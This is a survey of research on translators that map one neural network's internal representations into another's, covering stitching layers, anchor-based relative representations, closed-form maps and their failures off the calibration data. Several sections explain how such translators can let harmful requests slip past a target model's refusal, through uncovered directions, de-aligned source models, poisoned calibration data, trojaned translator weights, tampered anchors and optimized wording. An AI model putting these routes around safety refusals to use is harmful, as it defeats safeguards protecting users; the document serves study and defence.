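# Translators between neural network representations: how they fail and how they can be attacked

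## What a representation translator is and how it can fail

A representation translator is a function that converts the internal vectors of one neural network into vectors that another neural network can use. Researchers have built translators to join halves of separately trained image classifiers, to let a language model take in pictures, to convert text embeddings from one system's format to another's, and to give one language model another's internal representation of a text. Most translators are small compared with the networks they connect, and many are little more than a matrix. Researchers usually fit them on ordinary inputs and test them on more inputs of the same kind, which leaves open how they behave on other inputs and whether an attacker can exploit them.

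### Representations and their axes

A network processes an input in a series of layers. Each layer produces a list of numbers, often several thousand, which is the network's representation of the input at that layer. A representation is a point in a space with one axis per number. A property of the input, such as being a request for something harmful, often corresponds to a direction in this space, and the further a point lies along that direction, the more strongly the property is present.

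Training does not fix which axis of a representation carries which property. *Understanding Adversarial Transfer* (Gupta, Schaeffer and colleagues, 2025) shows this with a network whose output is f(x) = w · φ(x), where φ(x) is the representation of the input x and w holds the weights of the last layer. If we replace every φ(x) by Q⁻¹φ(x) and w by Qᵀw, where Q is any invertible matrix, the two changes cancel. The new network gives the same output as the old one for every input, although its internal numbers can all be different. There is no reason for two networks that start training from different random weights to end up with the same version of the representation.

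The arrangement of the points relative to one another is more stable. In *Exploiting Similarities among Languages for Machine Translation*, Mikolov and colleagues (2013) noticed that the vectors for the English words "one" to "five" and the Spanish words "uno" to "cinco" form similar patterns, and suggested that rotating and scaling one pattern might produce the other. *Persistent Representational Misalignment Induces Vision-Language Model Failures* (2026) gives a condition under which this works exactly. If all vectors have length one, and the cosine similarity between any two concepts is the same in both spaces, then a linear map that preserves distances takes each concept's vector in one space to its vector in the other. Shared analogies ("king is to queen as man is to woman") do not guarantee even a linear map.

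Real networks meet the condition only roughly, but often well enough. In *DuoJEPA* (2026), which translates between embedding spaces trained separately on different types of data, an unconstrained linear map did at most marginally better than a pure rotation. In *Latent Space Translation via Semantic Alignment*, Maiorca, Moschella and colleagues (2023) trained classifiers on the representations of one image network and then fed them those of another. On CIFAR-10, a collection of small pictures in ten classes, accuracy was 16% without translation, 93% with a fitted rotation, and 95% when each classifier worked with its own network.

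### Fitting a translator

The source model supplies the representations. The target model receives them after translation and produces the output. In a native run, the target model reads the input itself, without a translator.

To fit a translator, one runs both models on the same inputs, the calibration data, and records for each input i a source vector sᵢ and a target vector tᵢ. The simplest method then looks for the matrix W that solves

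min over W of Σᵢ ‖W sᵢ − tᵢ‖²

W should bring the source vectors as close as possible, in total squared distance, to the vectors the target model computes natively. This is an ordinary least-squares problem with a closed-form solution. Mikolov's group used it in 2013 with pairs of words as calibration data, and current translators between language models are still based on it. Common variants add a constant offset or restrict W to rotations.

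Direct matching fits the translator to the target model's own vectors, tᵢ. Task-loss matching instead adjusts the translator until the combined network does well on some task, without using the tᵢ, which constrains it less. As Grant (2025) explains in *Model Alignment Search*, the translator can then use parts of the source representation that have no effect on the source model's behavior. It also needs only one adequate vector per correct answer, so it can omit most of the natural variation in the target model's representations. In small recurrent networks that Grant trained to count, a translator whose outputs all lay in a single plane reproduced the behavior almost perfectly.

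With either method, the calibration data constrain the translator only in the regions they cover. Elsewhere, its output depends on the form of the map and on incidental details of the fit. This is easiest to see when a representation has two numbers instead of several thousand.

### Two perfect fits with wrong answers

Suppose the true relation between two models is a 90-degree rotation, so an input that the source model represents as (a, b) is (−b, a) in the target model. The calibration inputs happen to have source vectors (1, 0), (2, 0) and (3, 0), and so target vectors (0, 1), (0, 2) and (0, 3). Because b is zero in all of them, every matrix that sends (1, 0) to (0, 1) fits these points exactly, whatever it does with b. Standard least-squares routines return the smallest such matrix, called the minimum-norm solution. Its rows here are (0, 0) and (1, 0), so it gives b no weight.

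The source model now represents a new input as (1, 0.5). The correct translation is (−0.5, 1), but the fitted matrix gives (0, 1). If the target model refuses a request whenever the first coordinate is below −0.3, it would refuse this one when processing the input itself, but it answers when given the translated representation. The fitted matrix has zero error on the calibration data, and testing it on more data of the same kind would not reveal this error.

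The opposite error occurs when the calibration data do vary in b, but only just. Take the four source points (1, ±0.01) and (2, ±0.01). The target's first coordinate should be −b. Add to it an error of 0.05 with the same sign as b, so that the recorded value is 0.04 where b is 0.01, and −0.04 where b is −0.01. The contributions of a cancel, and the least-squares coefficient on b is

Σ b·t / Σ b² = 0.0016 / 0.0004 = 4

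where the correct coefficient is −1. The fit is again perfect on the calibration points. At b = 0.5, however, the first coordinate comes out as 2.0 when it should be −0.5. An error of 0.05 has grown to 2.5, because b = 0.5 lies fifty times further out than anything in the calibration data. The refusal disappears here too. And a harmless input with b = −0.1, which natively gives 0.1, now gives −0.4, so the target model refuses it for no good reason.

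Errors that line up less neatly can also distort the coefficient. If a coin toss decided the sign of each of the four errors, the coefficient would be correct in 6 of the 16 possible cases, 1.5 or −3.5 in eight, and 4 or −6 in two. More calibration points would average out these random errors, but they would not remove an error that depends on b, such as one caused by a curve in the true relation that no matrix can represent.

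The usual precaution is a ridge penalty, an extra term λ‖W‖² that discourages large entries in W. *Cross-Model KV Cache Transfer in LLM Families* (Heo, Shafipour and colleagues, 2026) needs one because its method predicts each target vector from as many as tens of thousands of source numbers. These come from layers that resemble one another, so plain least squares is close to having no unique solution. The paper sets λ to 0.01. In the toy example, where the scale is arbitrary, the same value reduces the coefficient from 4 to about 0.15, and b = 0.5 then yields 0.08. That is much less extreme than 2.0 but nearly zero, so the penalty has mostly replaced the second error with the first. No choice of λ gives the coefficient the right sign, because the relationship in the calibration data has the wrong sign.

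### The same gap in language models

Armstrong, Ayoobi and colleagues found the first of these errors in real models (*Interpretability Is Not Model-Specific*, 2026). They fitted ridge maps between 11 language models of 1 to 72 billion parameters and used them to translate a refusal direction from one model to another. A refusal direction is the average representation of harmful instructions minus that of harmless ones. Adding it to a model's internal vectors makes many models refuse even harmless requests. They measured success by how strong this effect was with the translated direction, compared with the target model's own refusal direction.

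A map fitted on 5,400 ordinary questions from nine domains recovered 54% of the effect. One fitted only on school mathematics problems recovered 2%. Adding 16 harmful and 16 harmless prompts to the ordinary questions raised recovery to 102%. The models and the type of map were the same in all of these runs, so the shortfall came from the calibration data.

They also prove that a linear map must behave this way under certain assumptions. If the two models correspond linearly on the prompts concerned, apart from noise unrelated to the source vectors, the carried direction is expected to differ from the native one only in the part that the calibration data don't cover. A direction in which the data never vary becomes zero, like b in the first example. From this they derive a coverage score between 0 and 1, which needs no labels from the target model. Refusal runs recovered 99% of the effect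 on average when the score was at least 0.95, and 4% when it was below 0.8.

The score is useful against the first error but helps little against the second. In the example with the coefficient of 4, the coverage of b is 1 when there is no ridge penalty. The theorem does not apply to this example because the error varies with b and is therefore not unrelated noise.

A map can also fail on a topic that its calibration data covered. The ordinary questions included 600 from ARC, a science exam benchmark, yet the map fitted on them carried over almost none of a direction for picking correct ARC answers. That direction operates on a question followed by a candidate answer, but the calibration data contained only questions. Maps fitted on one domain also did badly on others. On new prompts from their own domain, they reached an average R² of 0.48, where 1 is perfect and 0 is no better than always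 guessing the mean. On the other eight domains, the average was −1.94, which means the squared error was nearly three times that of guessing the mean.

Gorbett and Jana (2026) had more success in *Ventriloquist LLMs*. They fitted maps between the late-stage representations of language models using Wikipedia articles and film reviews, then applied the maps to unrelated classification tasks. The maps mostly transferred, and up to 128 examples from the task closed most of the remaining gap. The two findings may well be compatible. Varied text could cover the directions that separate common topics but miss those that matter for refusing a request, though neither paper tests this directly.

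A translator's average error is a poor guide to its effect on the target model's behavior, because where the error falls can matter more than its size. In the toy example, the target model's refusal depends only on the first coordinate, so an error of 0.5 there can change whether the model refuses, while the same error in the second coordinate has no effect. Heo and colleagues found something similar at full scale. Across 12 pairings of models, R² had a correlation of −0.20 with the accuracy that the target model kept on a reasoning benchmark.

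### What an attacker can control

An adversarial input is one that somebody has altered on purpose to make a model err or misbehave, unlike the troublesome inputs discussed so far, which turned up by chance. In the 2025 taxonomy from NIST, the US standards institute, such an input stays similar to the original but changes the model's prediction to one the attacker chooses. In a transfer attack, the attacker builds the input on one model, the surrogate, and uses it against another, the victim. A white-box attacker knows the weights of the models involved and can calculate which change to the input will have the most effect. Gupta and colleagues distinguish data-space attacks, which alter the input itself, from representation-space attacks, which alter a model's internal vectors.

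A translator adds to the places where an attacker can interfere. Baser, Jain and colleagues (2026), in *Latent-in-the-Middle*, examine most of them for translators between language models:

- The input. The attacker sends a request, or plants text in a web page or document that the source model will read. This takes no special access.
- The source model. The attacker supplies the network that does the reading, for example a de-aligned model, a copy from which someone has removed the trained tendency to refuse. A translator accepts vectors from any network with the expected architecture.
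- The calibration data. Small errors in the right places can have large effects far from the data, as the coefficient of 4 illustrates. NIST calls attacks through training data "data poisoning".
- The translator's weights. The attacker provides a finished translator that passes ordinary checks and misbehaves only when the input contains a particular trigger.

Knowledge and control are separate matters. An attacker may know every weight in the system and still be able to change only the input.

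### Three causes of the same failure

Suppose a target model refuses a harmful request directly but answers it through a translator. One possible cause is translation error, where the source model represents the request correctly, as (1, 0.5), but the translator maps it to (0, 1). Calibration data that cover b would fix this.

A translator can also faithfully transfer something harmful from the source. A de-aligned source model might represent the same request as (1, 0), with no trace of the property that triggers refusal. An exact 90-degree rotation then gives (0, 1). The target model receives the same vector as before, but this time the translation is exact, so fitting the translator better won't help.

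The remaining cause is deliberate optimization against the translator. Suppose the fitted map computes the first coordinate as 0.05a − b, a slight departure from −b. For b = 0.5 and any a between 1 and 3, the result is −0.35 or lower and the target model refuses, so ordinary tests don't reveal the error. An attacker who knows the weights can search for wording that leaves b unchanged and raises a to 5. The first coordinate is then −0.25 and the target model no longer refuses, although the same wording still gives −0.5 when the target model processes it natively.

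Experiments need several comparisons because a higher rate of harmful answers does not by itself identify the cause. Baser and colleagues send plain harmful requests through an aligned source model and compare the results with the target model's native behavior. They also compare them with the source model alone, since a source that refuses less often could pass that weakness on. Replacing the source with a de-aligned copy, while keeping the translator fixed, shows how much the target model inherits from the source. For optimized attacks, the baseline is the same method used against the target model alone. They also include a control without a translator, in which a model continues from the internal vectors of a close relative with the same architecture, so translation error cannot explain any failures there.

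The causes can also act together, because an attacker who controls the source model is still subject to the translator's errors. Those errors do not always help the attacker. In a few of the tested settings, the target model refused harmful requests more often through the translator than without it.

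## 2015–2023: stitching layers, anchors and closed-form maps

Researchers built the first translators between neural networks to compare what the networks had learned. Two copies of an image classifier that start from different random weights end up with different internal numbers, and researchers wanted to know whether the copies had learned different things or had only arranged the same things along different axes. Lenc and Vedaldi proposed a test in *Understanding image representations by measuring their equivariance and equivalence* (2014, presented at a conference in 2015). They joined the first layers of one network to the last layers of another with a small trained layer, and measured how well the hybrid classified pictures.

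### Joining two half-networks

Let s(x) be the vector that the first layers of the source model compute for an image x, and h the remaining layers of the target model. The stitched network is

F(x) = h(W s(x))

where W is the stitching layer. In a native run the target model computes h(t(x)), with its own vector t(x) in place of W s(x). Training adjusts W and leaves both networks as they were. Lenc and Vedaldi used convolutional networks, which keep a list of numbers for each position in a grid laid over the picture. Their W applies the same linear filters at every position, so it has few weights for its size.

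The target model was AlexNet, a classifier for the 1,000 categories of the ImageNet picture collection. Its first guess is wrong for 43% of test pictures. The source models had nearly the same architecture, but one had learned from ImageNet, one from Places (a collection of scenes), and one from a mixture. The hybrids made these errors on ImageNet, in percent:

| Stitched after layer | Source trained on ImageNet | Source trained on Places | Source trained on both |
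|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 43 | 43 | 43 |
| 2 | 46 | 47 | 46 |
| 3 | 46 | 50 | 47 |
| 4 | 46 | 54 | 49 |
| 5 | 50 | 65 | 52 |

Without a trained W, the error was above 99%, but with one, even the worst hybrid did far better than guessing. Lenc and Vedaldi concluded that the first two layers hold generic image codes that any of these networks can use, while deeper layers are more specific to the task.

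In an extended version of their paper, Lenc and Vedaldi (2018) stitched networks of different designs and found that features can transfer well in one direction but not the other. Feeding features from VGG16 into the last layers of AlexNet, a less accurate network, cut the error from 42.5% to 34.9%. Feeding AlexNet features into VGG16 almost always reduced accuracy. No stitch from VGG16 into the newer ResNet-50 brought the error below 90%. Lenc and Vedaldi tentatively attributed this to ResNet-50's shortcut connections, which VGG16 lacks.

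They also stitched a network to itself. The ideal W is then the identity matrix, but training W from random values didn't quite find it, and the error rose modestly. So some of the added error in any stitched network comes from imperfect fitting, even when the representations are compatible.

### Two objectives

Lenc and Vedaldi fitted W by task-loss matching. Csiszárik, Kőrösi-Szabó and colleagues (2021), in *Similarity and Matching of Neural Network Representations*, set this beside direct matching and compared the two on the same networks. Direct matching is the least-squares problem of the previous section. Task-loss matching solves

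min over W of Σᵢ ℓ(h(W sᵢ), yᵢ)

where ℓ is a penalty for wrong outputs and yᵢ is the desired output for the calibration input xᵢ. This can be the correct label or whatever the target model itself gives for xᵢ. Csiszárik's group mostly used the latter and found that the choice made little difference. The important difference is that h, the part of the target model that will use the translated vectors, appears only in the task-loss objective.

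"Similarity and Matching of Neural Network Representations" trained pairs of networks with the same architecture from different random weights, then joined them with a stitching layer. On ResNet-20, a small classifier for CIFAR-10, training this layer on the task loss gave hybrids nearly as accurate as the target model. Even the worst stitch, after the first layer, kept 80% of the target's accuracy. Direct matching, which fits the layer to the target's activations by least squares, did fairly well at many layers, but accuracy collapsed at several others. Task-loss training sometimes got stuck when it started from random values but worked consistently when it started from the least-squares solution. The paper concluded that one affine layer (a matrix plus a constant offset) is enough to match separately trained networks of the same design.

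Least squares makes the distance between the translated vectors and the target model's own vectors as small as possible, so task-loss training that starts from the least-squares solution can only increase that distance. The hybrid's predictions still improved. Csiszárik and colleagues explain that this is because the least-squares calculation doesn't include where the target model's decision boundaries lie.

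Lenc and Vedaldi had seen the same thing in an experiment with upside-down images, which raise AlexNet's error from 43% to about 75%. They fitted maps inside the network to undo the flip. From the third layer on, maps fitted to reproduce the upright images' features did so more closely than maps fitted to the classification task, but led to less accurate classification.

Csiszárik and colleagues also restricted W to rank 4, 8 or 16, so that its output could vary in only that many directions. Direct matching by least squares then keeps the directions that account for most of the variation in the fitted vectors. Task-loss matching picked other directions and kept more accuracy at the same rank. Some directions in which the data vary little must therefore matter a good deal to the classifier. Errors in those directions add little to the direct-matching loss, and the same would be true of errors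 in a refusal direction that ordinary text hardly activates.

They also showed that a similarity score is easy to fool. Centered kernel alignment (CKA) measures the similarity of two sets of representations from 0 to 1, and their stitched ResNets averaged 0.92. They then stitched a network to itself and trained the stitching layer to lower CKA while keeping the accuracy. CKA fell below 0.7, and accuracy hardly changed. In their impact statement, they warn that such work could help a malicious user avoid detection methods based on representational similarity.

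### Stitching as a measure of quality

In the same year, Bansal, Nakkiran and Barak (2021), in *Revisiting Model Stitching to Compare Neural Representations*, independently turned stitching into a general yardstick. They define the stitching penalty as

penalty = (lowest error of h(W s(x)) over all allowed W) − (error of the target model)

A penalty of 3% means replacing the target model's first layers with the source model's lowers accuracy by three percentage points. A negative penalty means the replacement raises it.

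Networks that differed only in their random starting weights had stitching penalties of at most about 3% on CIFAR-10, whichever layer the stitch came after. This held for several convolutional networks and for a vision transformer, which processes an image as a sequence of patches. Bansal's group conjectured that it holds for almost any two networks trained by the same procedure.

They then compared networks with different training. Self-supervised networks learn from unlabelled pictures, and only a simple classifier on top of them is trained with labels. Stitching them into an ordinary ImageNet classifier gave penalties of up to 5%. In a similar test on CIFAR-10, the penalty never exceeded 3%, although CKA ranged from 0.35 to 0.9 depending on the layer. Even a network trained only to tell animals from objects could supply the first half of a ten-class classifier with only a small penalty.

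The hybrids improved when their first layers came from a better network. The first layers of a network trained on 25,000 pictures raised the accuracy of one trained on 10,000, and layers from wider or longer-trained networks also helped. Bansal and colleagues took this as evidence that successful networks converge on similar representations, and that more data, width or training time produces better versions of them.

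The argument holds only if W realigns the source vectors without learning the task itself. A control experiment tested this by stitching in the first layers of an untrained network. The penalty was high, especially at deeper layers, so a linear W could not make up for missing features. This control is reasonable, but it rules out only one way of getting a good score for the wrong reason. Later work found stitched networks that score well on representations quite unlike the target model's own.

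All these hybrids were tested on the same kind of images that W was fitted on. Bansal's group experimented only with ordinary networks and suggested stitching adversarially trained ones as future work.

### Describing an input by its anchors

A stitching layer has to be fitted anew for each pair of networks. Moschella, Maiorca and colleagues (2022), in *Relative Representations Enable Zero-Shot Latent Space Communication*, avoided this by changing what the networks pass on. They choose a set of reference inputs, the anchors a₁ to aₖ, and let every model encode them. Each model then describes a new input x by its cosine similarity to each anchor:

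r(x) = (cos(s(x), s(a₁)), …, cos(s(x), s(aₖ)))

This list is the relative representation of x. A classifier trained on one model's relative representations can take another model's as input without further fitting. The method doesn't work with an existing classifier, because the classifier must be trained on relative representations.

Suppose a model represents an input as (3, 4) and two anchors as (1, 0) and (0, 1). The vector (3, 4) has length 5, so its cosines with the anchors are 3/5 and 4/5, and the relative representation is (0.6, 0.8). A second model rotates everything by 90 degrees, so the input becomes (−4, 3) and the anchors become (0, 1) and (−1, 0). The cosines are still 0.6 and 0.8 because rotation preserves angles.

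Other differences between models do change the angles. If the second model doubles the second axis, the input becomes (3, 8) and the anchors (1, 0) and (0, 2), which gives about (0.35, 0.94). If it instead adds 2 to every first coordinate, the result is about (0.78, 0.98). Either way, a classifier that should receive (0.6, 0.8) gets the wrong description. Moschella and colleagues acknowledge that shifts are a problem in principle but point out that many networks center their representations.

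Relative representations also discard information. In three dimensions, with anchors (1, 0, 0) and (0, 1, 0), the inputs (3, 4, 12) and (3, 4, −12) both have length 13 and both become about (0.23, 0.31). Neither anchor has a component along the third axis, so the sign of the third coordinate is lost. The least-squares map has the same problem when its calibration data don't cover every direction. Relative representations also lose a vector's length, whatever the anchors are, since (6, 8) has the same cosines as (3, 4).

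Real models seem to differ mainly by something close to a rotation. Moschella's group compared FastText and Word2Vec, two sets of English word vectors trained on different data, on about 20,000 words. In the original coordinates, the two vectors for a word had an average cosine similarity of 0.01. With 300 random anchors, this rose to 0.86, and a word's best match in the other set was usually the same word.

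They next stitched autoencoders, networks in which an encoder compresses a picture and a decoder reconstructs it. When one network's encoder fed another's decoder, the average error was about 101 with ordinary representations and 8 with relative ones. An unstitched model with relative representations had an error of 2.8. In classification, relative representations reduced accuracy only slightly when the encoder and classifier had been trained together, but swapping encoders reduced it more. In sorting questions by type, the swap lowered the F1 score (a measure of accuracy that runs to 100) from 88 to 76, compared with a score of 21 for stitching with ordinary representations.

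### Anchors from elsewhere and anchors that fail

The most informative test of domain shift used Amazon product reviews. Moschella's group trained a classifier to separate good from bad reviews in English, then gave it relative representations from encoders for other languages. The anchors had to exist in each language. In one version they were reviews put through machine translation, and in another they were matching sentences from Wikipedia, which have nothing to do with shopping. These were the F1 scores:

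| Language of the reviews | Ordinary representations | Anchors: translated reviews | Anchors: Wikipedia |
|---|---|---|---|
| English | 92 | 90 | 90 |
| Spanish | 44 | 83 | 79 |
| French | 54 | 78 | 70 |
| Japanese | 49 | 66 | 66 |

Using anchors from the wrong domain lowered scores by at most eight points. Moschella and colleagues attribute this to the encoders, which had learned from varied text and could represent both kinds of sentence. The result is encouraging, but whether a review is positive is a broad property that a varied set of sentences is likely to cover. The experiment doesn't show what happens to a property that is absent from the anchors. The refusal maps of Armstrong's group improved greatly with 32 additional prompts, which suggests that this case could be much harder.

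Translation also loses some directions whenever there are fewer anchors than dimensions. In one comparison of image encoders, 500 anchors described 768-dimensional vectors, which left at least 268 independent directions uncovered. In another, RexNet was the only encoder with more dimensions than anchors. On CIFAR-100 (small pictures, here in 20 groups), classifiers trained on RexNet's representations scored 80 with RexNet but only 53 to 60 when given another encoder's representations. Classifiers trained on the other encoders still scored 75 to 85 after a swap. The pattern is less clear on ImageNet, where the largest drop, from 79 to 31, came when another encoder's classifier received RexNet's representations.

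A bad choice of anchors can ruin the method by giving different inputs the same representation. If both anchors in the two-dimensional example are (1, 0), the inputs (3, 4) and (3, −4) both become (0.6, 0.6). Using word vectors, Moschella and colleagues compared random anchors with frequent words, words near the centers of clusters, and words spread as far apart as possible. The results were similar, though methods that covered the space well did slightly better. All four are sensible ways to choose anchors, so the comparison is weak evidence of how the method would perform with anchors chosen to do harm.

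None of these experiments involves an adversary, but the geometry suggests two places to attack. Someone who controls only the input could put the harmful part of a request in a direction that the anchors miss, so that the source model would encode it but the target model would not receive it. Someone who can tamper with the anchors could do more, by making one input look like another to the target model. If the source model's second anchor is secretly changed from (0, 1) to (0, −1), the input (3, 4) arrives as (0.6, −0.8), which is how the target model would normally receive (3, −4). With several hundred anchors, replacing one would change only one coordinate, so an attacker would probably have to replace many.

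### Closed-form maps between models

Maiorca and colleagues, a group that overlaps with Moschella's, dropped the common description and went back to mapping one model's vectors onto another's. They used the anchors only to fit the map. The target model's existing classifier can then be applied to the mapped vectors, but each ordered pair of models needs its own map, so six encoders need 30.

They compared several kinds of map. The affine map, W s + c, is the most general, and they fitted it by gradient descent, in small steps. The linear map leaves out the offset c and comes from ordinary least squares. The orthogonal map can only rotate or reflect, and it is the solution to what statisticians call the Procrustes problem:

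min over W of Σᵢ ‖W sᵢ − tᵢ‖², with WᵀW = I

This also has a closed form. The matrix C = Σᵢ tᵢ sᵢᵀ has a singular value decomposition C = U D Vᵀ, which splits it into a rotation or reflection, a stretch along the axes, and another rotation or reflection. Leaving out the stretch gives the answer, W = U Vᵀ.

Before fitting, they standardize each coordinate by subtracting its average over the anchors and dividing by its standard deviation. After the mapping, they reverse this using the target model's averages and standard deviations. Standardizing corrects for shifts and for stretches along single axes, like the doubled axis that distorted the relative representation above.

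The CIFAR-10 accuracies in the previous section come from tests that combined six image encoders with one another, and likewise a set of language models, with simple linear classifiers on top. Average accuracy in percent on other tasks was as follows, where "native" means that the classifier worked with its own encoder:

| Task | Native | No translation | Relative | Linear | Affine | Orthogonal |
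|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-100 (100 classes) | 76 | 7 | 30 | 62 | 68 | 71 |
| MNIST (handwritten digits) | 96 | 15 | 50 | 89 | 94 | 91 |
| TREC (types of question) | 87 | 20 | 36 | 74 | 82 | 79 |
| DBpedia (encyclopedia topics) | 78 | 7 | 16 | 62 | 66 | 66 |
| IMDB (film reviews) | 61 | 50 | 51 | 57 | 59 | 59 |

All the direct maps did much better than relative representations, except on film reviews, where even the native classifiers were not much better than chance. Maiorca and colleagues conclude that these encoders differ mostly by an orthogonal transformation.

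Every orthogonal map is also linear, so a linear map fitted by least squares must fit the anchors at least as well as the orthogonal map from Procrustes. But the linear map did worse on new inputs in all five tasks. A likely reason is that the number of anchors was close to the number of dimensions. An unconstrained matrix can then fit the anchors almost exactly, including their noise, and the noise grows on new inputs. When Maiorca's group scaled every vector to length one instead of standardizing, accuracy on the question task fell from 74% to 44% with the linear map, but only from 79% to 77% with the orthogonal one.

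They also translated from text to images. They trained classifiers on the photographs in a collection of illustrated news articles, then gave the classifiers translated representations of the text. Some classifiers did better on the translated text than on the photographs, because the text encoders captured an article's topic better. A target model can therefore benefit from translation if the source model is stronger.

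For autoencoders, affine maps came slightly closer to the target vectors than orthogonal ones, which the paper takes as a sign that these networks differ by more than a rotation. The choice of map had little effect on the reconstructed images. On CIFAR-10, the reconstruction error was 0.05 with an affine map and 0.06 with an orthogonal one.

Maiorca's group tested domain shift by exchanging encoders and classifiers between CIFAR-10 and a grayscale copy of it. This shift is mild because the objects and classes stay the same.

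### What an orthogonal map does off-distribution

The two-dimensional examples from the previous section show how an orthogonal map behaves where it has no data. In those examples, the true relation was a 90-degree rotation from (a, b) to (−b, a), and the target model refused whenever its first coordinate was below −0.3.

In the example where b was zero in all the calibration data, least squares ignored b. An orthogonal map can't do this, because it has to preserve length. The calibration data determine what happens to a, but b, the property that triggers refusal, can become either b or −b in the target model. For the new input (1, 0.5), the first coordinate is therefore 0.5 or −0.5, and nothing in the calibration data favors the correct value.

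In the other example, b varied slightly and small errors turned its coefficient from −1 into 4. Procrustes uses only the sign of this trend, so it sets the coefficient to 1. At b = 0.5 the first coordinate is then 0.5 instead of −0.5. The target model still produces an output from this wrong value, but the error is 1.0, compared with 2.5 for least squares. If we allow only rotations and not reflections, the data on a determine the map, and it is exactly right. This works only in two dimensions, because with thousands of dimensions, ruling out reflections fixes only one sign among many.

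Standardizing brings the large error back. The standard deviation of b over the calibration points is 0.01, so b = 0.5 becomes 50. The orthogonal map leaves it at 50, and reversing the scaling on the target side, where the recorded values had a standard deviation of 0.04, gives 50 × 0.04 = 2.0, the same value that plain least squares produced. Real models are probably less extreme, since they tend to spread a property over many coordinates, each of which also varies for other reasons. Still, only the middle step of the procedure is orthogonal, and the scaling before and after it can magnify errors in directions that the anchors barely cover.

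### Alignment with few pairs or none

Relative representations and closed-form maps both need anchors, which are inputs whose corresponding vectors in the two models are known. Several later methods try to use fewer. One starts from a few known pairs and finds more anchors by optimization. Another, latent functional maps, links neighboring points within each model into a graph and matches the large-scale structure of the two graphs. It can run with a few anchors or, in one version, with none. Two doctoral theses, Moschella's *Latent Communication in Artificial Neural Networks* (2024) and Maiorca's *The Geometry of Meaning in Neural Manifolds* (2026), trace this line of work.

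In 2026 a group at Lawrence Livermore National Laboratory showed that the shape of the data alone can be enough. Narayanaswamy, Thopalli and Liu (2026), in *Unsupervised Latent Space Alignment with Hyperspherical Geodesic Matching*, scale all vectors to length one, so that each model's data form a cloud of points on a sphere. They then look for the rotation or reflection R that makes one cloud lie as closely as possible on the other. The measure of fit is

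J(R) = average over all i and j of exp(−θᵢⱼ² / 2σ²)

where θᵢⱼ is the angle between the rotated source vector i and the target vector j, and σ determines how near two points must be to count as close. Every source point is compared with every target point, so the method never needs to know which ones belong together. It starts from a random R and improves it step by step.

Many starting points lead to a false match in which dense regions lie on the wrong dense regions. The group therefore ran the search 50 times and kept the result with the highest J, which in their experiments was a good guide to a correct alignment. They tested it on pairs of identical image classifiers with 1,024 pictures. A Procrustes map that knew all 1,024 pairs served as the comparison. Accuracy of the stitched networks in percent was:

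| Dataset | Procrustes, all pairs known | Geodesic matching, no pairs | Latent functional maps, no pairs |
|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST | 96.8 | 96.6 | 27.7 |
| CIFAR-10 | 73.5 | 72.8 | 19.6 |
| CIFAR-100 | 34.5 | 31.2 | 1.4 |

On these datasets, knowing the pairs improved results by at most about three points. But the conditions were favorable, because the two networks had the same architecture and training data. Both also seem to have encoded the same 1,024 pictures, so each picture's representation in one network had an exact counterpart in the other. A search takes about an hour. Narayanaswamy and colleagues report that the method often still needs anchors for more complex spaces, such as those of FastText word vectors or CLIP, a model that represents pictures and text together. With very few English–French word pairs, the method found many more correct translations than the alternatives.

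An attacker who has obtained vectors from an unknown model usually can't run that model to produce matching pairs. The text-embedding translator vec2vec was built for this situation and works without pairs.

Symmetry limits all such methods, as Narayanaswamy's group notes. The four source points (1, ±0.01) and (2, ±0.01) are an extreme case. The correct rotation sends (a, b) to (−b, a), but the reflection that sends (a, b) to (b, a) produces the same four points in the target model. Both maps have the same J, so more restarts can't show which is correct. One known pair with nonzero b would identify the correct one. Without such a pair, the method has an even chance of reversing the sign of b, which would also reverse the target model's decision to refuse.

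## 2022–2026: stitched networks that score well on unfamiliar representations

Bansal's group took a low stitching penalty as evidence that two networks hold similar representations. But they joined layers only at matching depths, which left open whether layers with quite different functions would stitch just as well. In *Model Stitching* (2023, with results presented at a workshop in 2022), Hernandez, Dangovski and colleagues tested this by joining layers at every combination of depths.

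### Joining distant layers

They trained 16 small ResNets, each with 10 to 18 layers, to more than 90% accuracy on CIFAR-10. They then stitched all 256 ordered pairs, connecting every block of the source model to every block of the target. They expected each source layer to work well only with its counterpart in the target and perhaps a neighbor or two.

Instead, accuracy stayed near 90% whenever the source layer was at least as deep, relative to the length of its network, as the target layer was in its own. The target model could take the output of a late source layer at one of its early layers, process it again, and still give the right answer. Stitches from an earlier source layer to a later target layer, which skip layers, did worse. The pattern also appeared between ResNet-18 and ResNet-34.

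Like Bansal's group, Hernandez and colleagues ran controls with untrained networks. They replaced either the source or the target with one. Accuracy was again low almost everywhere, so the stitching layer hadn't simply learned to classify pictures. *Towards a Learning Theory of Representation Alignment* (2025) also proposes stitching from a random network to measure unwanted learning.

Hernandez and colleagues offered two explanations. The first is that late layers may keep more detail about the picture than researchers usually assume, or at least enough to identify its class. The second, which they called the hacking hypothesis, is that the stitch may produce vectors that differ from the target model's own but still lead to the correct class.

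Their tests of the second explanation were inconclusive. Stitches trained on the task usually produced vectors further from the native ones than stitches trained to match them did, but the gap was smaller and less consistent than they had predicted. They also stitched intermediate layers into the first layer of a network, so that they could view the output as a picture. The pictures lost detail as the source layer got deeper but showed no other clear pattern.

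### A detector for each layer

Balogh and Jelasity (2024) gave much stronger evidence in *How not to Stitch Representations to Measure Similarity*. They trained ten ResNet-18 networks and ten ViT-Ti networks (small vision transformers) on CIFAR-10, each from different random weights. They then stitched every network to itself and to the others of its type, at every pair of blocks. Each affine stitching layer started from the direct-matching solution, calculated from 100 pictures. For task-loss matching, they then trained the layer for 30 passes through the data.

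A sensible measure of similarity should rank a layer as most similar to itself. It should also be able to find the corresponding layer in another network of the same design. The percentages of layers for which each measure did this were:

| Measure | Itself, ResNet-18 | Itself, ViT-Ti | Counterpart, ResNet-18 | Counterpart, ViT-Ti |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Task-loss matching | 63.75 | 24.17 | 35.28 | 10.00 |
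| Direct matching, by accuracy | 100 | 100 | 66.39 | 11.85 |
| Direct matching, by distance | 100 | 100 | 92.50 | 25.19 |
| CKA | 100 | 100 | 96.11 | 34.81 |
| Guessing | 12.5 | 8.3 | 12.5 | 8.3 |

The perfect scores for direct matching within one network are less impressive than they look, because the identity matrix solves that problem exactly. But task-loss matching started from the same solution, so the extra training must have caused its failures. In some of these failures, a distant layer may have beaten the right one by only a fraction of a percentage point. Even so, a measure that gives distant layers nearly the same score as the right one isn't much use for telling them apart.

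To find out what the stitches were producing, Balogh and Jelasity trained a separate detector of off-distribution activations for each layer. Each detector is itself a classifier that takes the layer's activations as input and gives a score z_c to each class c. From these scores they computed an energy,

E = −log Σ_c exp(z_c)

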